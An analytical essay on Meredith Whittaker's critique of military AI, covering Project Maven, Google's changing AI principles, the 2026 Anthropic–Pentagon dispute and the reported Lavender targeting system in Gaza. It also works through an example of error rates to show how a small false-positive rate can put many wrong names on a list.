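# Meredith Whittaker on military AI after Project Maven

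## Project Maven and Whittaker's work since

Meredith Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and a long-standing critic of the large technology companies. She worked at Google for thirteen years. In 2018, near the end of that time, she helped lead a staff protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with machine learning, and Google decided not to renew its contract. She has continued to write and speak about AI in war since leaving Google. Her years there are relevant because her argument depends at least as much on how technology firms make money as on how weapons work.

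### What Maven asked of Google

Military drones record far more video than analysts can watch. Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, founded Project Maven to deal with this on 26 April 2017. His two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), said the team's first job was to "augment or automate" going through drone footage, picking out what mattered and passing it on, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State. The software would detect objects in the video, classify them and raise alerts. Work wrote that after this succeeded, the team would bring similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence.

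Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, who ran the team, described the plan at a conference that year. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he wanted algorithms that could recognise 38 classes of object, and he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He thought the Pentagon could build this only with commercial partners. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

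Google won its part of the work in September 2017 through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. The public found out in March 2018, when The Intercept and Gizmodo broke the story. The Intercept (2018) described the task as helping analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones so that the military could better target its bombing of the Islamic State. The contract ran for 18 months. Google executives played it down as a $9 million job, but The Intercept found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

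### The staff letter

Google insisted that the work was for "non-offensive" purposes, Fortune (2018) reported. This was fair in a narrow sense, because software that labels objects in a video does not fire at them. But analysts use the labels, and commanders use the analysts' findings. Global News reported that employees feared the military would apply the technology to drone strikes and other lethal attacks, despite assurances to the contrary from Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business. The two sides disagreed more about how much responsibility Google had for these later uses than about what the software did.

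In an open letter, the employees told Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". Some of their reasons were commercial. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* includes their warning that the contract would damage the brand and make it harder to hire. Their moral reason bears more directly on the "non-offensive" defence: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

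More than 3,100 employees had signed the letter by 4 April 2018, according to The Washington Times (2018). By the start of June, more than 4,000 had signed, according to a Bloomberg report published by Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Reports of how many people resigned vary more. The Intercept counted nearly a dozen and Bloomberg at least a dozen, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens. About a dozen is probably the safer figure.

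Academics backed the employees with their own letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who campaign on autonomous weapons. The academics added a demand that Google's parent company, Alphabet, not use the personal data it collects for military purposes. Whittaker returns to that concern repeatedly in her later work.

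Whittaker seems to have been a leading organiser of the protest, but it is unclear whether she wrote the staff letter. Some biographical accounts credit her with writing it, while Time describes her as someone who helped lead mass protests inside the company. An account on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research body she co-founded, credits another employee, the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, with drawing attention to Maven in an internal blog post, and does not mention who drafted the letter.

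In the same account, Whittaker, who then led Google's Open Research Group, called the discovery that her employer was helping to strengthen drone warfare "a watershed moment". She worried about the precedent it would set. If Google had managed it "without any internal backlash, dissent", she said, "we would have crossed a significant line". On this view, the $9 million Maven contract was worth fighting because of the contracts that would follow it.

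### How it ended

On 1 June 2018, Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019, with no follow-on. She made no promise about other military work. Her division was pursuing a much larger Pentagon contract, a multibillion-dollar cloud computing deal called JEDI.

Greene had also told employees in April that Google was drafting ethical principles, and had apologised for signing the Maven contract without them. Pichai's company published these on 7 June 2018. Most of the document concerns general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The part that answered the protest was a list of applications that Google promised not to design or deploy:

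- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Google left itself some room here. Where it saw a material risk of harm, it would still go ahead if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
- "Weapons or other technologies" that serve chiefly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", whether by purpose or by implementation.
- "Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms." Google did not specify the norms.
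- "Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights."

Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", but Google's new rule more narrowly banned weapons and things whose principal purpose is to injure people. The rule might not have excluded Maven itself, because a company that regards image recognition for drone analysts as "non-offensive" could argue that the technology's principal purpose is to save the analysts time. Google kept its list of excluded uses until 4 February 2025, when it removed the limits on weapons and surveillance. Legislators complained about the change in a letter on the U.S. Senate (2025) website.

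The protest did not stop the Pentagon either. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated in an email to staff that the company would not renew the contract, but added that another, unnamed technology company would take over the work. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, thought he was hedging on the promise to cut ties completely. The employees did change Google's own conduct, for some years at least. Nolan (2026), a technology reporter at Fortune, judged that the backlash left the company wary of any project that would help the US defence industry.

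### From Google to Signal

The Google walkout of 1 November 2018 was separate from the Maven protest and much larger, though people often confuse the two, partly because Whittaker helped organise both. About 20,000 employees walked out, mainly over the company's handling of sexual harassment and more broadly over fairness and openness at work. In April 2019 Whittaker and fellow organiser Claire Stapleton wrote an internal letter, obtained by Fortune (2019), accusing Google of retaliating against them. Whittaker left in July 2019. She said that Google had also forced her to abandon her work on AI ethics. Google denied any retaliation.

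Whittaker and the researcher Kate Crawford founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. The institute says Whittaker is still its chief adviser. From November 2021 she advised Lina Khan, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. She advised Khan on the link between the harms of AI and the concentration of corporate power. Whittaker became president of Signal in September 2022.

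This record gives her authority on corporate data, computing power and internal politics, because she saw from the inside how a large platform company turned towards machine learning. She told Time that her doubts began around 2013, when someone asked her to fund a system that would predict genocides. She wanted to know how the system would define a genocide and what would happen if its output "tips the scales". She has less authority on particular targeting systems, since she has not held military posts and relies on what journalists have uncovered. She also has a stake in the argument because she runs an organisation that presents itself as the alternative to the companies she criticises. That is a reason to check what she says against other evidence, though not to dismiss it.

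### Her later texts, and three terms

Whittaker made her fullest statement on AI in war in her acceptance speech for the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize, which The New Institute, a research institute in Hamburg, lists for 15 May 2024 in that city. She asked the audience to forgive her for using an occasion meant for thanks to deliver "an urgent call". She also spoke about the moral dangers of predictive drone targeting at a public conversation during the prize festival, according to The New Institute's *Meredith Whittaker on AI, Tech Power and Surveillance*.

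The speech, in a copy on NewsBlur, centres on what she calls the surveillance business model, a phrase Fortune (2022) had attributed to her soon after she joined Signal. Companies using this model earn money by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to predict and influence them, chiefly through advertising. Advertisers want to reach the people most likely to buy, and finding those people requires knowing a good deal about everybody, so a company that depends on advertising always has a reason to collect more data.

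Drawing on the scholar Matthew Crain, Whittaker traces the surveillance business model to the 1990s. She says the Clinton administration made two mistakes when it set the rules for the commercial internet. It put no limits on data collection by private companies, and it endorsed advertising as the way to pay for online services. Early firms then built up enormous amounts of data and the computing power to process it. In 2012 researchers showed that techniques from the 1980s could recognize images much better with large amounts of data and powerful computers. The companies that had grown rich from advertising were best placed to exploit this finding. Whittaker therefore argues that today's AI is a product of that business model.

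Whittaker concedes that new methods have appeared since 2012, but maintains that data and computing power still determine who wins. This persuasively explains why so few firms can build large AI systems from start to finish, and one can accept it while thinking far better of the technology than she does. It is weaker as an account of what AI is. She calls the term "artificial intelligence" marketing, but one cannot tell what a company's models can do from where it got its computers and data.

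Some of the most useful behavioural data is metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who contacted whom, when and from where, rather than its content. Encryption of the kind Signal uses prevents outsiders from reading a message, but someone who sees only a list of calls may still be able to work out who a person's relatives are, where that person sleeps and when the routine changed. Patterns like these can help an advertiser guess what a person will buy or an army guess whether someone is a militant, though the army may be wrong.

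The other main text is *Mind the Gap*, an October 2024 paper by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Whittaker of Signal. *Mind the Gap* is about foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that can be adapted to many tasks. Its examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and image generator DALL-E. A developer trains such a model once, on a vast body of text or images, and customers then put it to uses that the developer may never have planned. The same model can help a student with an essay and an intelligence officer with a report. Whittaker and her co-authors are concerned with customers like the intelligence officer, and with the personal information that the training data often contains.

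Whittaker has continued to speak in public since then, often on privacy. In September 2025, at *The Individual in the Machine*, an event held by the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, she discussed how to protect individuals from powerful platforms and operating system makers.

Whittaker makes three main arguments about AI in war. The first is that large technology firms are becoming defence contractors, selling armies and governments the infrastructure they built through the surveillance business model. The second is that AI targeting systems such as Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to rate Gaza's residents by their likelihood of being militants, apply the methods of online advertising to killing. The third, which she makes with Khlaaf and Myers West, is that commercial foundation models are unsafe for military use because the personal data in them can help an adversary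 find targets and the models give attackers new ways into military systems.

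## Technology firms' return to defence work and Google's 2025 change of principles

In her Hamburg speech of May 2024, Whittaker said the big AI companies "are moving to become defense contractors", which she called a "particularly distressing trend". Google had given up Maven six years earlier, but she now thought the industry as a whole was moving towards defence work, largely for money.

### The revenue argument

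Her reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A handful of companies control the data and computing power behind large-scale AI, and everyone else rents from them. She described start-ups such as OpenAI as "barnacles on the hull of the Big Tech ship" and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as "a kind of subsidiary of Google and Amazon".
2. These companies have to keep growing, and defence contracts are "a key part of their revenue model".
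3. Military classification and corporate secrecy hide most of the terms, so the public cannot tell what the companies have sold.
4. An army that wants an AI targeting system needs this kind of infrastructure, so whoever controls the infrastructure controls access to the weapon.

Whittaker concluded that "the whims of Big Tech companies, alongside those of a given US regime" decide who gets such weaponry (reprinted in jmason.ie, *Meredith Whittaker’s speech on winning the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize*, 2024).

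Whittaker's claim about concentration is the easiest to accept. Her claim about revenue is weaker, and the one figure she gives for it should be interpreted with care.

### What the $53 billion measures

Whittaker said in a speech that the five largest US military contracts with major technology firms between 2019 and 2022 had combined ceilings of $53 billion, and credited the figure to Tech Inquiry, a group that tracks government contracts. The figure seems to come instead from *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González 2024), which Brown University's Costs of War project published four weeks before the speech. The project credits Tech Inquiry with a different figure, $28 billion. Whittaker probably confused the two figures' sources, a small error that does not affect the total.

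A contract's ceiling is the most that the government may spend under it. With large cloud contracts, an agency usually signs with one or more suppliers, promises them a small minimum, and places orders as needs come up, so spending can stay far below the ceiling. JEDI, the cloud contract that Google was pursuing during the Maven protest, is an extreme case. The Pentagon awarded it to Microsoft in 2019 with a ceiling of $10 billion and cancelled it in 2021, having spent almost none of that. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the $9 billion ceiling of its replacement, so none of them can count on any particular part of it.

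Even if the government had spent the full $53 billion over four years, that would have been about $13 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had combined sales of nearly $1 trillion in 2022, so the contracts would have made up a little over 1% of their revenue. Whittaker added that these were only the contracts the public knew of, but undisclosed contracts would have to be many times larger to make military work a "key part" of revenue in the ordinary sense.

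Her argument is stronger when it is based on costs. Training and running large language models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* argues that consumer revenue alone cannot cover this. For a company spending more than it earns, a government that pays reliably and signs long contracts may be a valuable customer even if it accounts for a small share of current sales. This is plausible for AI developers but less so for Google, which can draw on its enormous advertising business.

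The companies that have gained most from the military's interest in AI also differ from those Whittaker has in mind. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* picks out Palantir, which sells data analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous systems. Both have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. Neither depends on advertising, so a company can do very well out of military AI without ever having had the surveillance business model.

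Her point about secrecy holds up better. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth now favours Other Transaction Authority agreements, which cut much of the red tape of ordinary contracting. One expert told the magazine that they are also a perfect vehicle for "sweetheart deals". The magazine said it was too early to judge the broad effect of the new policies, but faster deals with fewer procedural steps are unlikely to leave outsiders better informed.

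### Military money and research

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, which predates her writing on military contracts, Whittaker (2021) compared the technology industry's hold over AI research with the US military's hold over science during the Cold War. The military shaped what academics worked on and punished those who dissented. She argued that technology companies had gained similar influence because researchers needed their data and computers, and that the companies were increasingly trying "to silence and sideline critics".

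In 2021, Whittaker used the military as a historical parallel for her concerns about the technology industry. By 2024 she was describing the military as the industry's customer. The two texts imply, though she does not quite say so, that many of the people best placed to check whether a military AI system works may depend on its makers for the means to do their research. That is a problem for oversight, but many researchers still criticise these companies in public, including at the institute she co-founded, so the capture is at most partial.

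### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed the whole list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including the entries on weapons and surveillance. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, announced the new version in Google's *Responsible AI* without mentioning the removal.

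Three general tenets replace it: "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". The commitments that could constrain Google come further down the post, where it says it will "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 list had a similar balancing test but ruled out weapons entirely, whereas weapons are now subject to the test like other work.

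Google will also consider whether a job needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". Manyika and Hassabis did not explain how this would affect a decision. Presumably Google would more readily sell an army a standard product than one its engineers had to build for it.

One of their reasons was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into something becoming as pervasive as mobile phones. Another was that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks that companies could draw on. Their other reasons were geopolitical. Countries were competing to lead in AI, they wrote, and "democracies should lead". They also wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

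The appeal to common frameworks does not help much, because some of the most important rules leave out military use. The European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The argument about democracies is more serious. It explains why Google might want to do defence work, but not why it also needed to drop its promise about surveillance that violates international norms, since a company can arm democracies and still keep that promise.

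Whittaker is not known to have commented publicly on the revision. Her earlier argument suggests how she might see it, though this is inference. If a company's need for income pushes it towards military customers, it will keep a rule it wrote for itself only about as long as doing so costs it little income. On that reasoning, restoring the 2018 list would not solve much, since Google could delete it again.

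### The case for working with the Pentagon

There is a stronger opposing case than the one Google's blog post made. If AI makes armies more effective, some country will have the best military AI, and it may be China if a democracy's most capable companies refuse to work on it. Refusal also does not stop the work, as when another company took over Google's part of Maven. A protest that moves a contract from a careful supplier to a careless one could leave the people under the drones worse off.

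One argument for leaving these decisions to the government is that voters can remove it, but not Google's management or engineers. A Pentagon official made this argument during the dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. In an Associated Press account quoted by Common Dreams, the official said that the Pentagon "has only issued lawful orders" and that the military was responsible for using the company's tools legally. On this view, a private supplier that can veto particular operations is making defence policy.

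This is awkward for Whittaker because she makes a version of the same complaint. She objects to companies' whims deciding who gets weapons, and a company that refuses to sell is using that power. She could reply that declining to build something is different from governing, and that she objects to both companies and governments acting out of public view. But that reply implies that law should set the limits, and she does seem to want this. In the same speech she joined a German group of computer scientists in demanding that states outlaw targeted killing supported by such systems and treat it as a war crime.

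The opposing case also has a weakness, since "lawful" only works as a limit if someone independent can say what is lawful. Common Dreams noted that the Pentagon was then fighting to cut the retirement pay of Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, over a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. The need to compete with China also doesn't settle the terms of any particular contract. A company might accept nearly everything the Pentagon asks for and refuse one or two points, as Anthropic tried to do.

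### Anthropic's refusal

In 2025 Anthropic reportedly became the first AI company cleared for classified operations, according to the digital rights group EFF. The trouble began in January 2026, when Anthropic began to suspect that the military had used its AI in an operation, through a partnership with Palantir. This is better evidence for Whittaker's point about secrecy than anything in her speech, because the company that made the model had to guess how its customer had used it.

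The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could not "in good conscience" support the clause, Fortune (2026) reported. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) allowed that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objected that today's models were not reliable enough. The surveillance exception was also narrow, since it offered nothing to people outside the United States, including the Palestinians in Gaza, about whom Whittaker was most worried in 2024. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* criticises AI companies generally for treating non-American users as "acceptable collateral".

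The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Wired, as quoted by EFF, had called a "scarlet letter" normally reserved for companies that do business with countries such as China. Under it, the Pentagon would refuse to deal with firms that used Anthropic's AI in their defence work, so Anthropic stood to lose much more than one contract. The government also signed a deal with OpenAI for classified missions. Yet the Pentagon confirmed, according to Fortune, that Anthropic's Claude Opus had been key to preparing the American and Israeli strike on Iran.

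Anthropic went to court, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California suspended the blacklisting while the case went on. She called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in The Verge's *AI vs the Pentagon* (2026). Her order did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic. Constantin reported that by September the Pentagon's chief technology officer was saying that 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, expected the rest to follow within weeks.

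A court could, at least for a time, protect Anthropic's right to refuse, but the Pentagon still took its work elsewhere, and Anthropic's two exceptions do not bind the new suppliers. This strongly supports the view that abstaining leaves the work to rivals, although the move took most of a year. The evidence for Whittaker's position is mixed. She was right that the government of the day matters a great deal, but less right about companies choosing whom to arm, because Anthropic, the one that tried to choose, had little choice. Her description of Anthropic as "a kind of subsidiary of Google and Amazon" also looks less accurate after a year in which Anthropic fought the Pentagon and Google signed with it.

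### OpenAI's terms and GenAI.mil

When OpenAI announced its own agreement, it said the deal ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. It also promised to keep the models in the cloud, run its own safety software, and involve OpenAI staff with security clearances.

These limits sound very close to the ones the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for requesting. The difference seems to be in the wording. The clauses OpenAI published allow all lawful purposes, and they bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so if it relaxed its rules on human control, the contractual limit would shrink too. Such a clause may still be worth having, since it gives OpenAI grounds to complain or leave if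 the military breaks its own rules, but the company would first have to find out about the breach on a classified network.

Most military use of commercial AI models is probably routine. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers these models to its roughly three million military and civilian staff. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI soon agreed to add theirs. Staff can use such tools to draft memos and summarise documents. This makes it hard to limit AI by listing forbidden uses, because the software summarises intelligence about a village in the same way as it summarises a travel policy. These uses also fit Google's revised principles, which allow for general-purpose technology. But the distinction between general-purpose and military technology is blurring, and by September 2026 Vincent was reporting early deployments of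 frontier models tuned for the military.

### Google's agreement and its staff

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the military's pressure for looser limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, messaging the chief executive, and drafting a framework that was never evaluated. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but Turner says it later quietly signed an agreement.

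EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks. Turner reports that Hassabis insisted afterwards that Google's principles "haven't changed". If Hassabis meant the 2025 text, he may well have been right, since it contains no ban on weapons or surveillance that such a deal could break. Turner also responds to the argument about democracies, saying that Google could work with Western governments and compete with China without giving in to every demand Trump makes.

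Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported that a Google director resigned in June over the contracts, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that she left over the company's current military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. EconoTimes, citing the BBC, reported that other staff had left or were preparing to. There is no sign that any of this changed Google's position.

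A protest worked in 2018 but failed in 2026. Quartz attributes the change to the cost of AI, which is close to Whittaker's explanation, but several other things had also changed. Maven was a small contract for work that Google's engineers still had to do, so their refusal mattered. By 2026 Gemini already existed, seven other companies had signed agreements, and the government had just shown what it would do to a company that held out. Fear of the government would explain Google's decision to sign about as well as desire for revenue does, and the public evidence does not clearly distinguish between the two. The distinction matters for Whittaker's argument because a company that signs mainly out of fear would probably keep signing even without the surveillance business model.

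### Limits in law

A statute would be harder to undo than a company's principles, and the Pentagon could not rewrite it alone. Because Congress is elected, a statute would also meet the objection to unelected companies setting such limits, so both sides ought to be able to accept one in principle. The Verge reported that Senate Democrats have tried to "codify" Anthropic's two limits.

A law modelled on Anthropic's exceptions would still leave foreigners exposed to surveillance, and it would not cover targeting systems in which a person gives the final approval. Classification would also make breaches hard to detect. Privacy International wants governments to stop using national security law to evade scrutiny and to tell the public how they deploy these companies' technologies against people. Unless the Pentagon disclosed such uses at least to Congress or a court, enforcement would depend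 largely on the Pentagon reporting itself.

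## Targeting people by their data: the comparison with advertising

Lavender is one of the systems that a law modelled on Anthropic's exceptions would probably not cover. Whittaker discusses it more than any other weapon system in her 2024 speech, and she introduces it through a discussion of online shopping.

Whittaker gives the example of a scooter advertisement in her *Helmut Schmidt Future Prize Winner’s Speech* (2024), reprinted on the blog Minimize Regret. An advertising company holds data on the behaviour of millions of people. If your data resemble those of people who bought scooters, the company guesses that you would like one too and shows you the ad. The guess is often wrong, for instance because you may have bought a scooter last week, but a wasted ad does no harm.

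She then turns to signature strikes in the American drone war after 2001. In these strikes, the attackers may not know who a person is, and target them because their observed behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants. Whittaker says this "uses the logic of ad targeting", because the attackers rely on resemblance rather than knowledge of the individual. In her account, Lavender does this automatically across a whole population, which she calls "the AI-driven logic of ad targeting, but for killing". She adds that such a system depends on mass surveillance, since an army needs data on millions of people before it can compare them with a profile of a militant.

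A month before Whittaker connected Lavender with signature strikes, Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence* had called it "an AI for Signature Strikes" and recalled the admission by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and CIA, that "We kill people based on metadata." Whittaker adds the comparison with advertising, which in one respect is closer to Lavender than signature strikes are. The army can reportedly already name the people Lavender rates and link them to a home, but it has to guess whether they are militants. An advertiser likewise often knows whose account it is dealing with and guesses what the person wants.

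### What metadata can reveal

An army can make guesses like these without reading anyone's messages. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, in 2021, published a book that year describing a "target machine" much like Lavender. His examples of what could raise a person's rating include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. All of these appear in metadata or ordinary records. They also have innocent explanations, especially in a war, when people flee their homes and lose or lend their phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) cautions that nobody without access to Lavender can know which data it uses.

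Whittaker discussed metadata again in 2025, this time in relation to messaging apps. In February she told the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf that WhatsApp collects metadata that can show who messages whom and how often. In March, after American officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal chat about attacking Yemen's Houthis, she defended Signal and wrote that companies holding such "important, revealing data" hand it over when compelled. KSL's *Signal head defends messaging app's security after US war plan leak* (2025) also includes WhatsApp's response that it uses metadata to prevent spam and abuse, and does not keep logs of who everyone is messaging or calling.

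These remarks are about privacy and legal demands for data. They are not evidence that WhatsApp supplied anything to Lavender. In Sariel's example, an army could learn who belongs to a group without WhatsApp's help, from a captured phone or an informant.

### What six officers described

+972 Magazine, an Israeli publication, and its Hebrew-language sister Local Call published their investigation of Lavender on 3 April 2024 and shared the accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) reported the next day. They had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the current war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. According to the text in the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the army used several systems with separate jobs:

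- Lavender rates people. It gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
- The Gospel picks out buildings and other structures. Human Rights Watch, summarising press reports, lists tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.
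- Where's Daddy? follows the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when they enter a particular place, often the family home.

Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One of them, a senior officer identified as B., called this a peak, because the number depended on the score the army required to call someone a target. He said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

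At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that it had identified the person's affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases. The army then approved its lists wholesale. From that point, the officers said, they did not have to ask why Lavender had picked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was a man, which he could do by listening to a voice. That check would miss a mistake he called common, where a militant had given his phone to a son or an older brother.

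Two sources said the army would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. B. remembered the limit falling from 15 to five after the first week, which made it hard to bomb a house when the whole family was home, and then rising again. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mostly to save munitions, but another said the loose limits applied for most of his service.

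According to the sources, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes by the time the investigation appeared, partly because of American pressure. Whittaker left this out when she said in May that the army was "currently using" Lavender.

Six insiders agree on the main steps, which is good evidence that at least part of the army worked this way but weaker evidence of how many strikes resulted. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not confirm the tool's other technical details or establish when and where the army had used any of these systems.

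### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejects most of this. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to pick out militants or to predict "whether a person is a terrorist". It said Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for each strike, not by category. The IDF also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it rejected "outright" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

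Some of this is compatible with what the officers said, because the IDF was describing what its directives require and the officers what they did under pressure to produce targets. Officers ordered to examine each case may still have spent no more than 20 seconds on it.

The army's denial that it has any predictive system is harder to accept. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The slides, which +972 and Local Call obtained, showed that the tool learned the characteristics of known Hamas operatives and then rated other Palestinians by their similarity to them. The officer insisted, as the IDF does, that "people of flesh and blood" make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal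 analysis of the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong names

Whittaker told her audience that experts know this kind of matching is "hugely inaccurate". Whether that is fair depends on which error rate one means.

Suppose that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are militants, and that a system finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented for illustration.

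| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Everyone else | 22,700 | 2,247,300 | 2,270,000 |
| Total | 49,700 | 2,250,300 | 2,300,000 |

About 46% of the people on the resulting list are not militants, although the system is right about 99% of non-militants. Non-militants outnumber militants by so much that the 1% wrongly listed are nearly as many people as the 90% of militants correctly listed.

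The 10% error rate in the investigation is the share of Lavender's list that was wrong, rather than the share of non-militants it wrongly flagged, because the staff who checked the sample looked only at people the system had already selected. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were not militants. To match that 10% error rate in the illustration, the system could wrongly flag only about 0.13% of non-militants.

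Two things suggest that the true share was higher. First, the check measured accuracy at the threshold the army was using at the time, and officers later lowered the threshold on slow days. Lowering it brings in people who look less like known militants, so the error rate should rise. Second, the result depends on who counts as a militant. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the staff checking the sample used a similarly loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants.

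### How well the comparison holds

The comparison describes the method well. Human Rights Watch identifies the technique in the 2023 presentation as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with some people they have labelled as militants and a far larger number whose status they do not know. The algorithm learns what distinguishes the labelled group and searches for the same features in everyone else. Advertising platforms sell something very similar, called "lookalike audiences". A shop uploads a list of its customers, and the platform finds other users who resemble them. In both cases the people being sought are rare, and nobody has a reliable list of people outside the group.

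The comparison with advertising works less well as a claim about accuracy. Few people who see an online ad click on it, so an advertising system that was right nine times in ten would be remarkably good. If the army's figure is even roughly correct, Lavender was far more accurate than the scooter ads. Whittaker's stronger point is that the same error does far more harm in a military system. Advertisers also find out fairly quickly whether their guesses were right, because they can see whether people buy the scooter. After an air strike on a house, there may be nobody who can say whether the dead man was a militant, and an army that wrongly counts him as one will learn nothing from the mistake.

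Critics of the comparison can also say that advertising has no equivalent of the intelligence analyst. The IDF essentially made this point in its reply. Where analysts do check each name against other sources, a statistical rating is only a lead, like an anonymous tip. Whittaker says that Lavender "automatically puts people on a kill list" and does not mention the army's denial. Even by the officers' account, a person approved each bombing. But B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", so her description is close to what he reported for junior targets in those weeks.

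The most serious objection is that better data could spare civilians. An army that knows more about who is in a building can choose a smaller bomb or strike on another day. B. himself trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that AI could refine targeting, but finds that the evidence from this war points more to faster targeting than to more accurate targeting.

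One Israeli tool does seem to have had a similar purpose. It tracked more than a million phones to show how much of the population had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza, and officers told journalists they used it to help decide what actions to take and which weapons to use. Human Rights Watch objects that locating phones by cell tower is imprecise, and that Israel had cut the electricity people needed to charge them. More data can protect civilians, but a block full of families with dead phones could look empty, making an attack seem safer than it was.

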